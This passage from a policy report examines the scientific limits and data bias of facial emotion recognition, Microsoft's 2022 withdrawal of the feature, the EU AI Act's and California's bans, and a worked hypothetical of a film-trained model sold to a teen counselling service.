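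The EmotiW challenge's closest material to online teaching is a set of videos of adult students watching a lesson. For a product aimed at twelve-year-olds, the videos would match the situation but not the age group. The therapy app for autistic children that Banerjee and colleagues had in mind has a similar problem. Its model was trained mostly on adults, and the team's main test used posed photographs, not children in therapy. If the app misread a parent's or child's face, it could teach the child the wrong lesson, although nobody has shown that this happened.

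### What Microsoft withdrew in 2022

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers of its Face API, which Rhue and several other researchers had audited. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the feature. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the failure of the link between expression and emotional state to generalise "across use cases, regions, and demographics". The last reason covers both scenario and demographic bias. Microsoft also feared that customers would use the outputs to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

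Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that Microsoft's withdrawal applied only to the Azure Face service and to open-ended access. For other systems that infer emotions, from faces or anything else, Microsoft (2022) promised only careful analysis.

Microsoft also kept the technology for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This is hard to reconcile with the company's scientific objection, because a smile is no more reliable a sign of happiness when the app's user is blind. The exception makes more sense as a judgement about harm, because a blind user can check the app's output against the other person's voice and words, while an employer's software may just record a score.

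Google blocked its cloud tools from detecting certain emotions that they had identified inaccurately, according to Tech Monitor. This can remove the least accurate categories, but a system that recognises only happiness can still mistake a nervous smile for a happy one.

In its announcement, Microsoft reported that some errors in facial verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, had looked like unfairness between groups but came from dark or blurry images. It acknowledged that such images can be more common for some groups than for others. Better lighting may therefore help those groups more than adding their faces to the training data, and the same could be true of emotion recognition.

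By 2026, developers no longer needed a dedicated emotion service, because general-purpose models such as Gemini-3, which Guo and colleagues tested, could label emotions without special training. Withdrawing a specialised product therefore restricts access much less than it did in 2022. Developers who build on a general model usually cannot find out whose expressions were in its training data.

### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

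The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's explanatory *Recital 18*, reproduced by DATUREX, lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns sleepy drivers does not count as emotion recognition.

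This definition covers biometric data, which include faces and voices, so a program that reads only typed messages would seem to fall outside it. Merely detecting a visible expression or movement also falls outside it, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses. Software that reports raised lip corners is therefore probably exempt, unless it goes on to label the person "happy".

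Attention is harder to classify. The recital's list includes neither attention nor boredom, but it is not exhaustive. A supplier might try to avoid the rules by selling a boredom detector as an attention monitor.

### The ban at work and in education

EU lawmakers explained the ban in Recital 44 of the AI Act. They expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference and named its main shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These are close to the objections in Barrett's 2019 review.

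The lawmakers also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an employee or pupil cannot easily refuse to take part. Better training data would address the scientific concern but not the imbalance of power, so even a very accurate classroom system would remain illegal unless it served a medical or safety purpose.

The exception covers systems sold strictly for such purposes, for example therapy. It does not require evidence that the software is more reliable in those settings. A model that mistakes older people's neutral faces for sad ones will make the same mistake in a clinic.

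Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that the Act bans emotion recognition only in narrow cases, even though lawmakers themselves doubted the science. A possible defence is that a shopper can walk away from a camera more easily than a pupil can. This defence is weaker for police and border checks, which people also cannot easily refuse and which the ban on use in work and education does not cover.

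Call-centre software that analyses only the customer's voice is probably legal, because the customer is usually not at work. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, companies need safeguards to prevent the software from detecting workers' emotions. If both voices are on one audio channel, the software would first have to separate them reliably.

The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They rule out using webcams and voice recognition to detect emotions at work and in education, according to Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to assess each case individually.

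### Delayed duties for permitted uses

The Act classifies the emotion recognition it permits as high-risk, which brings duties on data, documentation and oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

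| Date | What starts to apply to emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the ban; duty to tell people when a permitted system is analysing them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including the rules on data |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The organisation that uses the system must inform people, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act.

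Systems that suppliers lawfully put on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for use by public authorities. A model trained on film clips could therefore stay on sale for years without evidence that it suits its users. Retraining it on data from more suitable people might count as a significant change, which would give the supplier a reason not to retrain it. The ban at work and in education has no such exemption for older systems.

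There was little enforcement experience in 2026. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that countries were still designating their authorities and that guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were unfinished. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had little practical experience with it.

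### "Sufficiently representative" data

The central rule on data, published in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The rule addresses both demographic and scenario bias. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting".

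Suppliers must also examine how the data were collected and labelled, what the data are supposed to measure, and which gaps remain. The article sets no minimum number of people and no maximum difference in accuracy between groups. It allows suppliers to meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so they can keep a narrow corpus and add the data it lacks.

Checking for bias requires knowing who is in the data, and EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let suppliers process this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Suppliers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they correct the bias. This could allow a supplier to ask participants about their ethnicity instead of using a classifier to infer it from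 their faces.

### California's ban for employers

On 30 September 2026, California enacted its own ban, which prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The penalty is up to $500 per violation. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that state laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 2027 for this ban.

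Unlike the EU ban, the law covers tools that collect employees' communications and activities as well as their biometric data, so inferring anger from a worker's emails would also be illegal. It leaves out pupils, whom the EU ban covers, and probably job applicants, who are not yet employees. The EU ban might cover applicants, because its recital refers to situations "related to the workplace", which could include an interview.

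Lawmakers also narrowed the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have banned inferences from the way employees walk and limited the use of facial recognition in dismissals. The final law exempts some aircraft, space and defence work under federal rules or contracts.

### A film-trained model for teenagers

Suppose that in 2028 a supplier wants to sell a new face model trained on AFEW to a video counselling service for 13- to 17-year-olds. The software would alert the counsellor when a caller looks afraid or sad. The ban probably does not apply to the callers, because they are not at work or in class, but the software must not analyse the counsellor's face, because the counsellor is at work.

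The supplier would have to show that its data suit these callers and these calls.

| Question | What AFEW provides | What the supplier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| What do the labels measure? | Annotators' impressions of actors | Callers' own reports of how they felt, or counsellors' judgements |
| Who was recorded? | In the 2013 version, 315 performers aged 8 to 76, with no record of ethnicity | Enough 13- to 17-year-olds, with results by age, gender and ethnicity |
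| In what situation? | Film scenes with chosen camera angles | Webcam calls in bedrooms and kitchens |
| How common is each emotion? | Similar numbers of clips for seven categories | The actual frequencies in calls, including long neutral stretches |

The supplier can start with the performers' ages, since AFEW records them. It should count actors who were teenagers during filming, not adults who played teenagers. Even this would be impossible with many other corpora, because most of those that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed do not report an age range.

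The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common the emotion is. Suppose the model detects 60% of frightened faces and wrongly flags 5% of all others. About 13% of the clips in AFEW's 2013 training and validation sets show fear. In 1,000 such clips, the model would give about 80 correct alerts and 43 false ones, so roughly two-thirds would be right. If only 1% of moments in real calls show fear, 1,000 moments would produce 6 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about one in nine would be right.

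Training data may be the cheaper part of the solution, since a small number of children supplied most of the improvement in Hallmen and colleagues' experiment. Testing takes many more people. To measure how often the model recognises sadness, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the supplier would need sad moments from about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 teenagers,

assuming one moment per person and a recall near 50%. Separate figures for girls and boys would take 192. If only one caller in four looks clearly sad during a recorded call, the supplier would have to record nearly 800 teenagers, and more to compare ethnic groups.

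Such recordings are the evidence most likely to be missing, because they would show distressed minors in private conversations. Many families would refuse, and the service might not want to ask. Volunteers could re-enact calls, but that would bring back the problem of acted emotion. The supplier may not know much about its starting model either. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs, but free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. If the supplier had downloaded a research model under such a licence, the model's creators would not have to explain who was in the training data.
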